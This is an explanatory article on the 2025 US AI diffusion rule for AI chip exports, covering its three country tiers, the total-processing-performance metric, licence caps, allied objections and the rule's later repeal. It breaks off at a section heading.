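# The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule: Country Tiers for AI Chip Exports, the Allied Backlash and the Bilateral Deals That Followed

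## US export controls on AI chips before 2025

The AI diffusion rule was a United States regulation that sorted countries into three groups for access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, published it on 15 January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule left 18 foreign partners almost unrestricted. Most other countries, including Israel, Switzerland and 17 of the 27 members of the European Union, Poland among them, faced caps on the computing power they could import. The existing near-ban on exports to China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo stayed in place. The Biden administration released the rule a week before leaving office. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce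 the rule, and formally repealed most of it in November 2026.

Many of the rule's mechanisms came from export controls that BIS had issued since October 2022, first on China and then on a wider group of countries.

### Why advanced AI takes so many chips

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Developers train the model by feeding it data, measuring the quality of its output, adjusting the weights slightly to improve it, and repeating. Training takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, much of which can run in parallel, so developers spread the work over thousands of specialised processors wired together into a cluster. In early 2025 the usual standard of comparison for these processors was the H100, made by the American company Nvidia.

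A rough calculation gives the scale. BIS took 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as the mark of the next generation of models. An H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, would need some 8,000 years to perform that many. A developer who wants the result in 90 days needs about 32,000 H100s. Purchases of that size are expensive and hard to hide, which is why chips make a better target for export controls than algorithms do. BIS drew the same conclusion: a government that controls where large clusters stand has some control over who can train the most advanced models. (The rule also restricted exports of the finished weights of the largest models, except those that developers publish openly.)

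The same chips also run finished models for paying customers, so a cap aimed at training affects hospitals, banks and cloud companies too.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and a shipment from Taiwan to Warsaw or Dubai may never enter the United States. Washington still claims authority over such shipments because the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, apply to the item regardless of who sells it. According to a legal decision on the rule by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, Commerce can require permission for an export from the United States, a reexport from one foreign country to another, or a transfer within a single foreign country. For example, US law applies when a distributor in Malaysia resells a controlled chip to a buyer in Thailand,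 because the sale is a reexport.

A chip made in Taiwan can be subject to US export controls because of the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers a foreign-made product if it results directly from certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment does. For AI chips, the rule also requires that the chip exceed a performance threshold and be bound for a covered destination. Almost all advanced chips meet the technology condition. The legal note *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, on the October 2022 controls, observes that every high-end chip has some direct or indirect connection to the United States.

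Before 2025, the controls covered the countries of concern described below. The diffusion rule replaced that list with the word "worldwide". The rest of the rule did not last, but the November 2026 regulation kept this change, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The controls left a large gap for remote access to chips. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent time on one in a third country. BIS substantially narrowed this gap only in November 2026.

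### Licences, exceptions and presumptions

A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, and the exporter must apply for it in advance. A licence exception is a standing permission to export a controlled item without applying, if the sale meets stated conditions. These conditions vary in strictness. In April 2024, for example, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) separated two exceptions for less sensitive chips. Exporters had to notify BIS before using one for sales to arms-embargoed countries, but not before using the other for sales to most other countries of concern. Neither exception covered the most powerful data-centre chips.

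When an export needs a licence, BIS states in advance how it will judge applications. A presumption of approval means that BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason to refuse. A presumption of denial means that it refuses unless the applicant can show why its case should be an exception, and few exporters try. Case-by-case review lies in between. The choice of standard can matter more than the licence requirement itself. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China, on certain conditions. Exporters still needed a licence but now had a realistic chance of getting one.

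### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

To decide which chips need a licence, and to add up shipments of different chips, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The technical notes to the control list define it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and the bit length is the size of the numbers involved. The factor of 2 is there because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers usually count both already, so in practice one takes the advertised operations per second, in trillions, and multiplies by the bit length. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

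1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or about 15,800 TPP.

Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which relies on skipping zeros, but the regulation does not count it. Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it uses shorter numbers. The H100 runs half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, so its TPP is the same in both.

A chip falls into the most strictly controlled class, entry 3A090.a on the control list, if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold, while its predecessor, the A100, only just qualifies at about 4,990. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls into the class if its performance density, roughly its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Without this second test, a buyer could match the computing power of a controlled chip by combining many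 small ones.

TPP is additive, so 1,000 H100s have a total TPP of 15.8 million. The White House used the same conversion when it announced the diffusion rule. Its fact sheet gave "roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs" for a limit that the regulation sets at 26.9 million TPP, or about 15,800 per GPU. (GPU, for graphics processing unit, is the common name for this type of chip.) TPP doesn't account for memory or the links between chips, both of which affect how useful a cluster is for training.

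### The country groups

Export law sorts countries into lettered groups, five of which matter here. A country can belong to several groups at once. The examples come from the lists in effect when BIS issued the diffusion rule.

| Group | Basis | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| D:1 | National-security concerns | China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan |
| D:4 | Missile-technology concerns | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Pakistan, Israel |
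| D:5 | US arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran |
| A:5 | Trusted partners, eligible for the widest exceptions | Germany, Japan, Poland, Switzerland |
| A:6 | Trusted partners, eligible for narrower exceptions | Israel, Taiwan, Singapore |

The chip controls treat Macau as if it were in D:5, the group of countries under a US arms embargo, although it is not under one. Israel is in both the Group D lists of countries of concern and the Group A lists of partners. When BIS extended its chip controls to D:1 and D:4, it exempted countries that were also in A:5 or A:6, so the extension did not cover Israel.

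These lists help explain why some allies were later angry. Poland and Switzerland had been in the same trusted group as Germany and Japan. The diffusion rule created a new and much shorter list of favoured countries, which included Taiwan but not Poland or Switzerland.

### From China to the Gulf, 2022 to 2024

In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. BIS said it feared that China's armed forces would use AI to plan operations, design weapons and run autonomous systems, and that its security services would use it for mass surveillance. BIS issued the controls as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, with public comment afterwards. It did the same with the major revisions of 2023, partly to stop buyers from stockpiling chips during a comment period, as GAO's *Export Controls* (2024) explains.

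The 2022 threshold covered only chips with both high computing power and fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia quickly began selling versions with slower connections in China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists these modified chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended this workaround by replacing the connection-speed test in the control-list entry for AI chips with measures of total processing performance (TPP) and performance density.

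The 2023 revision also required licences for exports to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which brought in Central Asia and the Gulf states. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) reported that BIS set a presumption of denial for the 22 arms-embargoed countries and Macau. Any company headquartered in one of those places, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered there, needed a licence wherever it operated. A Chinese firm could therefore no longer avoid the controls by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore or Frankfurt.

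The Gulf drew US attention because the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia wanted large numbers of chips and had close ties with China. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), US officials worried that Chinese institutions were renting computing power abroad or building data centres through shell companies. The test case was G42, an Emirati technology company. It obtained access to Nvidia chips only after months of talks, in which it agreed to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, remove equipment made by China's Huawei and take Microsoft as a partner. Washington got most of what it wanted, but nearly everyone involved found the process slow, and it was hard to see how officials could repeat it for dozens of countries.

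In October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* extended an older programme to data centres in countries where chip exports required a licence, except those in Country Group D:5. An operator that met strict physical and computer security requirements could then receive chips under one general approval instead of many separate licences, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. The diffusion rule later based its most generous exemptions on this programme.

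The US added another round of controls in December 2024, aimed mainly at China's ability to make its own chips. BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on, and greatly widened the foreign direct product rule, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

At the end of 2024, an exporter could send any number of H100s to a Polish, Swiss or Brazilian company without a licence, unless the company had a parent in an embargoed country. Shipments to the Gulf and China needed a licence, and applications for China were almost certain to be refused.

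### The case for a worldwide rule

Those earlier controls rested on the judgement that even a few advanced chips were dangerous in the wrong hands. For the diffusion rule, BIS instead considered how many chips anyone outside a small group of countries should have. It called this step a logical extension of the earlier controls and gave three main reasons for it.

One concern was diversion, the resale or smuggling of chips to buyers not allowed to have them. BIS cited public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was necessary. A worldwide licence requirement would show officials where chips were going and let them attach conditions. BIS held that even chips sold to an approved buyer in an allied country with its own strong export controls carried some risk of theft or diversion.

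The administration also wanted the largest clusters to stay in the United States and close allied countries. The White House said that the country must not "offshore this critical technology" and that the most advanced models should be trained at home. This aim is separate from preventing smuggling, and it burdens friendly governments more. A Polish data centre with flawless security and no Chinese customers would pose almost no risk of diversion, but it would still be a large cluster outside this group of countries.

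The remaining aim was to spread American security standards. Operators that accepted them could buy far more chips, and governments that aligned their export controls and technology security with Washington's could have their national cap doubled. The United States had used access to chips as a bargaining tool in much the same way with G42, but now the terms were published.

BIS acknowledged that restricting chip exports also had drawbacks. Foreign firms would find uses for AI that American firms would miss, but would need large numbers of chips to do so, and American developers might need clusters abroad to stay ahead. The Carnegie Endowment read the rule as a compromise between selling US technology as widely as possible and keeping physical control of the most capable systems. It judged much of the concept sound, but warned that the rule was complex and would need competent administration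 to avoid long delays.

### Timeline, January 2025 to November 2026

- **13 January 2025:** The diffusion rule took effect. Official publication followed two days later, and exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it.
- **13 May 2025:** BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported.
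- **19 November 2025:** Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to determine whether the May announcement was itself a rule in the legal sense, according to the law firm Pillsbury.
- **January 2026:** BIS eased its review of H200 sales to China. The diffusion rule was still formally in the regulations, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* pointed out.
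- **13 March 2026:** The White House office that reviews regulations announced that BIS had withdrawn a replacement rule submitted on 26 February, according to the blog Chemical Facility Security News, in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).
- **31 May 2026:** BIS confirmed that the headquarters test of 2023 still applied, ending a doubt that the unfinished repeal had created, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.
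- **19 November 2026:** BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It repealed most of the diffusion rule and imposed licence requirements on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

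## How the rule sorted countries into three tiers

The rule required a licence for exports worldwide. To avoid putting every order through the same process, BIS listed favoured destinations in paragraph (a) of Supplement No. 5 to Part 740 of the regulations. The list contains the United States and 18 other destinations. Twelve are in Europe: the United Kingdom, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Spain and Italy. The other six are Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand.

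Commentators called these 18 the first tier. The third tier was Macau and the 23 countries then under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The second tier was all other countries, about 150 of them. The regulation itself does not use the word "tier". It has only the favoured list, the older embargo list and a set of terms for all other destinations.

### What each tier meant for a buyer

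A company in a first-tier country could generally buy as many advanced chips as it wanted without a licence, under a new licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. The buyer did have to sign a one-time certificate, although an official summary quoted by Breaking Defense (2025) said that "no restrictions apply to chip sales" to these countries. In the certificate, the buyer promised not to pass the chips to anyone based outside the first tier without BIS's permission. A distributor in Munich, for example, needed that permission to resell chips to a university in Prague. The buyer also promised not to send the chips to uses or users that US export law prohibits, and not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train one of the very large models whose weights the rule controlled. The exporter had to send the certificate to Washington only if the buyer's chips added up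 to 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

In the second tier, small orders needed no licence but larger ones did. Each country had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, about 50,000 H100s. BIS would presume approval until it had licensed that amount for a country, then apply a "policy of denial", which appears stricter than a presumption of denial because the applicant has nothing to rebut. Data-centre operators that BIS had approved in advance had separate limits.

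These terms created a new licence requirement for chip exports to countries such as Poland and Switzerland. Exports to Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates had required licences since 2023, so the change was smaller for them. Nothing changed for the third tier, where BIS still presumed denial for any number of chips.

### Ten EU members in, 17 out

The line between the first and second tiers ran through the European Union:

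| First tier (10) | Second tier (17) |
|---|---|
| Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden | Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia |

The ten EU members in the first tier have about 70% of the Union's population. They include its five largest economies and the much smaller economies of Ireland and Finland, but not Poland, the sixth largest. All 11 members that were under communist rule during the Cold War were placed in the second tier, along with six that were not. BIS gave no sign that it meant to divide the Union along Cold War lines, but the split could easily look deliberate to people in Poland or Estonia.

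All 27 members apply the same EU regulation to exports of dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses). But each government issues its own licences and enforces the rules itself, so BIS might have had reasons to trust some more than others, though it did not publish any.

### The stated criteria against the list

BIS gave two criteria in the preamble, the explanatory text that precedes the regulation. The first was that the government "has implemented measures to prevent diversion of advanced technologies". The second concerned what BIS called an ecosystem, meaning conditions that would enable and encourage firms to use advanced AI for the common security and foreign-policy interests of the United States and its partners. When BIS discussed model weights later in the preamble, it restated the ecosystem criterion in terms of economic benefits. The two versions are different tests, since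 a country can have a thriving AI industry without sharing Washington's foreign policy. BIS gave no measure or threshold for either criterion and no findings about individual countries.

Outside analysts mostly described the list in terms of trust. Breaking Defense reported that the 18 countries on it had to be friendly and disciplined enough about their own export controls to keep American technology from leaking to China. In a Lawfare discussion, the analyst Janet Egan described the group as trusted partners such as the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), much of NATO, Japan, and others that met US export-control standards.

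NATO membership is a poor guide to the first tier. Twelve of the 18 in that tier belong to the alliance, but Australia, Ireland, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan do not. BIS put 19 of the 31 NATO members other than the United States in the second tier. These included the three Baltic states, three of NATO's founders (Iceland, Luxembourg and Portugal), and Poland, which in 2024 spent a larger share of its national income on defence than any other member. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that the administration had seemingly overlooked how closely Poland and the Baltic states were aligned with American strategic and economic goals. Neutrality does not explain the choices either, since Ireland, Austria and Switzerland are all militarily neutral but only Ireland made the first tier.

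Membership in the export-control regimes, whose members agree on which goods to control, should be more directly relevant to the risk of diversion. The four regimes are the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2024), the table of country groups in force when the rule came out, shows 17 of the 18 first-tier countries in all four and Taiwan in none. But 12 countries outside the first tier were also in all four: Argentina, Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Luxembourg, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Türkiye.

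Membership of the Missile Technology Control Regime does not seem to explain why some EU countries were placed in the second tier. The Baltic states, Croatia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia are not members, but Poland is and was still placed there. Missile controls also have no obvious bearing on data-centre chips.

In the same table, all of the 18 except Taiwan are in the older trusted group A:5. But BIS left out the other 20 of A:5's 37 members, including Switzerland and every second-tier EU member except Cyprus and Malta.

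| Destination | NATO member | Export-control regimes (of four) | Older trusted group | Tier in the 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes | 4 | A:5 | First |
| Ireland | No | 4 | A:5 | First |
| Taiwan | No | 0 | A:6 | First |
| Poland | Yes | 4 | A:5 | Second |
| Estonia | Yes | 3 | A:5 | Second |
| Switzerland | No | 4 | A:5 | Second |
| Israel | No | 0 | A:6 | Second |
| Singapore | No | 0 | A:6 | Second |

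BIS still used the older groups. For a less powerful class of AI chips, the diffusion rule kept the existing exemption for countries in A:5 and A:6, so Israel could keep buying those chips without a licence. And when an exporter notified BIS of certain sales to China or another embargoed destination, BIS would ask whether the chips were for the internal use of a company from the United States, an A:5 country or an A:6 country, so a Polish or Israeli headquarters still counted in the buyer's favour. BIS could reasonably argue that large clusters of the best chips call for a higher standard than small sales of weaker ones, but that would not explain why Spain met the standard and Portugal did not.

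Taiwan is the clearest case of a country chosen for some reason other than its formal status. Like Israel and Singapore, it was outside all four regimes and in A:6, and like Israel it also appeared in Group D. It was probably chosen because TSMC makes most of the chips in question, although the rule's separate exception for chips held for manufacture would have protected the supply chain anyway. Israel had clashed with Washington in the 2000s over arms sales to China, which may have counted against it, though BIS did not mention this.

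The Carnegie Endowment described the 18 more practically, as Five Eyes partners plus countries with key roles in the AI value chain. This description fits the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and South Korea, which makes much of the high-bandwidth memory. It fits Norway and Spain less well. It also doesn't explain why Israel was left out, since Nvidia designs much of its networking equipment there.

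The list more closely matches an intelligence-sharing group. Documents leaked in 2013 described a wider circle around the Five Eyes, often called the Fourteen Eyes, which adds Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. All 13 members other than the United States are among the 18 countries on the list, and the remaining five are Finland, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. There is no evidence that BIS worked from this grouping, and the overlap may reflect a common preference for rich, long-standing partners with capable security services. The officials who drew up the list do not appear to have publicly explained why they left particular countries off.

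The published criteria therefore fit the 18 countries, but they would also fit a list nearly twice as long. Diversion controls could plausibly justify separating Germany from Kazakhstan. Separating Germany from Poland required a further judgement that BIS did not disclose, whether about capability, politics or the number of large clusters Washington was willing to see abroad.

### The headquarters test: Frankfurt and Warsaw

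To use the licence exception for chips, a buyer had to be in a listed destination, and both the buyer and any ultimate parent had to be headquartered in one. The 2023 headquarters test had covered only companies from embargoed countries and Macau. The new test also covered companies from Zurich, Warsaw and Singapore. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* counts this restriction among the important exceptions to free shipment within the first tier. For example, the Swiss drug company Roche has large sites in Germany, but they would have failed the test because the parent is in Basel. An American company's data centre in Frankfurt would have passed because the United States was a listed destination.

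What happened to a company that failed is less clear. Suppose a Polish company wants 5,000 H100s for a data centre in Frankfurt. It cannot use the exception, and the order is too big to count as small, so the seller must apply for a licence. Two provisions on licence review then apply at once:

- For shipments to a listed destination, BIS presumes approval and sets no cap. Germany is a listed destination.
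- For shipments to a company with its headquarters outside the list, BIS presumes approval only up to a country allocation. Poland is outside the list.

BIS did not say which provision takes priority, and the preamble contains the same overlap. However, BIS planned to add up the chips "licensed to each destination", and its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) said licensed chips would count against the "host country's" allocation. The host here is Germany, which had no allocation, so the most natural reading is that the Polish company needs a licence but its chips count against no country's cap. A stricter official could still have cited the headquarters provision and counted the chips against Poland's cap.

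If a German company wants the same 5,000 chips for a data centre in Warsaw, the exception does not apply, because for chips it requires both the headquarters and the data centre to be in listed destinations. For model weights, the exception covers a German company's storage in Warsaw if the site meets certain security conditions. The chip seller again needs a licence, and two provisions apply. BIS presumes approval without a cap for companies from listed countries, but only up to the allocation for shipments to unlisted countries.

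The preamble describes the capped applicants as those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, outside the listed countries. On that reading, a German company would face no cap of its own. Its 5,000 H100s would still count against Poland's allocation, because Poland is the host, and would use a tenth of it. If the allocation ran out, a Polish company in Warsaw would face the policy of denial. The German company could cite the preamble and one provision of the regulation in favor of approval, but another provision could be cited against it.

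| | Polish company in Frankfurt | German company in Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Licence exception for chips | No | No |
| Allocation that the chips use | Probably none | Poland's |
| Treatment once Poland's allocation is full | Probably still a presumption of approval | Unclear; the preamble favours approval |

Both companies could have avoided the question by becoming approved data-centre operators, whose chips did not count against any country's allocation. For companies that relied on ordinary licences, BIS never had to resolve the question, because it announced two days before exporters had to comply that it would not enforce the rule.

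### No route from the second tier to the first

Governments had no procedure for changing their tier. BIS could add a country to the favoured list by amending the regulation, but it set no application process, timetable or regular review for doing so. The annual review it promised to conduct with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense covered the size of future allocations, not the membership of the list. Governments, like anyone else, could submit comments until 15 May 2025. But BIS had not said which criterion Poland failed to meet, so the Polish government could not know what to change.

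Paragraph (b) of the supplement was for "destinations that have provided government assurances to the U.S. Government", but it listed none when BIS issued the rule. A listing would have raised a country's allocation, at most doubling it, without moving the country into the first tier. Poland, for example, would still have had a cap, and a Polish company in Frankfurt would still have failed the headquarters test. The paragraph was still empty in late July 2025, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025).

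Promotion to the first tier was therefore a political decision for Washington. CNAS urged the Trump administration to promote Poland and the Baltic states if it kept the rule, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) later proposed better terms for India, Israel and Poland.

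## How the caps on chip exports worked

Companies in second-tier countries were subject to the caps. The rules for an order depended on the type of chip, its size and how much computing power BIS had already licensed for the country. The steps below applied to all buyers except approved data-centre operators, which had their own quotas.

### From order to licence

A company in Kraków that wanted AI chips would first have had to check whether the caps covered the model it had in mind. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, fell below the threshold, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). The most powerful gaming cards met the threshold, but a separate exception covered chips that the maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres. The company could have bought those cards without anyone notifying BIS, according to *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*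 (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis.

A licence exception called Low Processing Performance let each buyer receive data-centre chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 1,700 H100s, per calendar year without a licence.

An order of that size cost about $40 million, according to Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Such an order did not count against Poland's cap. The buyer had to certify that it was still within its limit, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping. For shipments of about 200 H100s or more, the exporter also had to notify BIS beforehand. The regulation, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, applied the limit to the ultimate parent company, so a corporate group could not raise its total by ordering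 through several subsidiaries.

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that the "overwhelming majority of chip orders" would fall under this exemption. That may well be true of the number of orders, but a single order for 100,000 chips involves more computing power than a thousand orders for 50 chips each.

The exemption was also less useful to small buyers than it looks, because it covered direct exports to the final owner but not sales through distributors or transfers within a country. On a plain reading, a Polish university would have needed a licence to buy one server from a reseller's stock in Warsaw, while a company ordering 1,700 chips directly from abroad would not.

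If the Kraków company wanted 10,000 H100s, the seller had to apply for a licence. The application had to state the chips' total TPP, here about 158 million, and include a purchase order or an equally firm contract. The contract could depend on BIS granting the licence. Licences generally lasted one year. These conditions made it harder for companies to reserve part of a national cap for chips they might never buy.

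BIS would presume approval as long as Poland's allocation had room, and 10,000 chips would have taken up a fifth of it. Once the allocation was used up, BIS would apply a policy of denial.

### What counted against the cap

Each country's allocation of 790 million TPP works out at slightly under 50,000 H100s:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s.

At early 2025 prices, that many H100s would have cost roughly $1.25 billion, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*.

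This was a single total for 2025 to 2027. Some press reports described it as an annual quota, which would have allowed three times as many chips. A sentence in the preamble that refers to chips licensed "in a given calendar year" may have misled them. So may the small-order limit, which did renew every January. But the regulation sets the 790 million TPP for the whole period and does not add it to the previous year's total. A country that used its full allocation in 2025 would have had to wait until after 2027 for more, as CSIS notes.

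Chips exported before 2025 did not count, so countries that had bought early kept their existing stock and still received a full allocation. Exactly what did count is less clear, because BIS described it in three ways:

- The regulation adds up the chips that BIS had *licensed* for each country.
- The press release, BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), refers to chips *exported* to the country.
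- The preamble refers to the *installed base*, and says that chips no longer count after loss, damage, failure, relocation or resale.

These could give different totals. A licence that the buyer never used would count under the first description but not under the other two.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated on its public page that exports would count toward the caps from 1 January 2025. But exports to countries such as Poland did not need a licence until 15 May, so BIS had no licences from which to total the earlier shipments. Patel and colleagues called it an open question how anyone would report them.

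### Doubling the cap through assurances

A country's allocation could as much as double, to 1.58 billion TPP (about 99,800 H100s), if its government gave sufficient assurances. The White House said the assurances would cover export controls, technology security and clean energy.

The State and Commerce Departments could start the talks by approaching a government, or a company could prompt them to do so. A company that needed more chips than the allocation allowed could say so in its licence application and name the officials in its own government whom BIS should contact. However, the regulation did not specify how large an increase each set of commitments would earn. A government that offered strict customs checks but no clean-energy plan could not have known in advance whether it would get 100%, 50% or nothing.

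### Fewer chips for the same cap

BIS capped computing power instead of the number of chips because chips differ so much, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains. A cap on the number of chips would have allowed more computing power with every new generation. Because the cap was set in total processing performance (TPP), a country could buy fewer chips as they got faster.

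Nvidia's B200, which succeeded the H100 generation, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore 4,500 × 8 = 36,000, and the country allocation buys

790,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 21,900 B200s.

The GB300, a later version, has a TPP of about 60,000.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | B200s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 | 450 |
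| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 21,900 | 13,200 |
| Country allocation, fully doubled | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 43,900 | 26,300 |

Assuming that chip performance doubles every 1.9 years, CSIS estimated that the allocation would cover only about 6,400 of the chips available in 2027. It concluded that caps that looked generous would become restrictive.

A country that waited for the B200 could import fewer chips under the cap but would have had no less computing power than one that bought H100s at once, because 21,900 B200s can do as much arithmetic as 49,900 H100s. The B200s would also use less electricity and space. The country's main disadvantage was that its cap stayed fixed while developers in the United States and the first tier could keep building larger clusters.

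The GB300 is a partial exception, because BIS counts a chip's highest score when the score differs between bit lengths. The GB300 reaches 60,000 only in 4-bit arithmetic, which is useful mainly for running finished models. In 8-bit arithmetic it scores about 40,000, the same as the earlier GB200. A company that wanted to train a model in 8-bit arithmetic would therefore have got about a third less computing power under the cap with GB300s than with GB200s.

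### The cap compared with large clusters

If one developer had put a country's whole allocation of 50,000 H100s into a single cluster and run it at 40% of peak speed, it could have reached 10²⁶ operations, BIS's threshold for the next generation of models, in about 58 days. The cap alone therefore did not rule out training such a model in a second-tier country, although several buyers would probably have shared the allocation.

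The largest clusters soon outgrew a country's allocation. When BIS set the quotas for approved operators, it estimated the size of a cluster about one year behind the frontier. Its estimate for the second quarter of 2025 was 949.5 million TPP, or 60,000 H100s, which already exceeded the country allocation. Its estimate for the end of 2026 was 4.27 billion TPP, more than five times the allocation.

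Actual clusters were larger still. By mid-2025, Elon Musk's xAI had about 200,000 H100s and H200s in its Colossus cluster in Memphis. The two chips have the same TPP, so this site held the equivalent of about four national allocations. Oracle planned to install about 400,000 GB200s for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. At 40,000 TPP each, these would total 16 billion TPP, or about 20 national allocations.

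In 2026, IFP, a Washington think tank, equated two million H200s with about one AI lab the size of OpenAI. A national allocation under the diffusion rule would have been about 2.5% of that number. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated that the January 2026 rule would allow sales of about 890,000 H200s and similar chips to China, if BIS approved the applications. That is about 18 times what the diffusion rule would have let Poland import under ordinary licences over three years. These figures don't show whether Poland or any other second-tier country would have wanted more than its allocation by 2027.

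### Shell companies and the small-order exemption

Thirty unrelated buyers, each using the full exemption, could bring more computing power into a country in one year than its allocation permitted in three. BIS intended the exemption to serve buyers such as hospitals and universities, but if the thirty were shell companies buying for one Chinese customer, they would be evading the export controls on a large scale.

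BIS tried to prevent this by excluding buyers with a parent company in an arms-embargoed country and by applying the limit to the ultimate parent. But both safeguards depended on officials knowing who really owned the buyer. Patel and colleagues doubted that officials would know, since Huawei had already used a complex network of shell companies to obtain chips and chipmaking tools. Anthropic, an American AI developer, strongly supported the rule but asked BIS to consider lowering the threshold because of the smuggling risk.

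Smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips between April and July 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited by the research group Epoch AI. At Anthropic's price, only about 25 orders at the exemption's limit would add up to $1 billion.

Even so, the exemption would have improved on the previous controls in most of the second tier. Before the rule, a shell company in Malaysia that hid its Chinese parent could buy any number of H100s without BIS knowing. Under the rule, it would have had to sign a false certificate and stay below 1,700 chips a year. But exports to the Gulf states and Central Asia had already required licences, so the exemption would have loosened the controls in some of the places that had worried Washington most.

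### First come, first served

Foreign-owned chips counted against a country's allocation, but BIS did not divide the allocation among buyers or reserve any of it for local ones. Patel and colleagues calculated that a single cloud company could use up an entire allocation by investing about $1 billion in a cluster of 20,000 GB200s. That company could be foreign and rent most of the computing power to customers abroad.

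The White House had said that the cap would ensure supplies for foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses. But the licensing policy gave them no priority over cloud companies, and the regulation gave the host government no say in who received licences. Local buyers that applied after the cap was used up could still have used the small-order exemption, but it would not have allowed a national research centre to buy 5,000 H100s in a single year.

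This gave companies a reason to order early. It also created a dilemma for operators waiting for BIS approval. If they kept buying, they could use up much of the national allocation and then be rejected. If they waited, a competitor might take the allocation first.

### No figure after 2027

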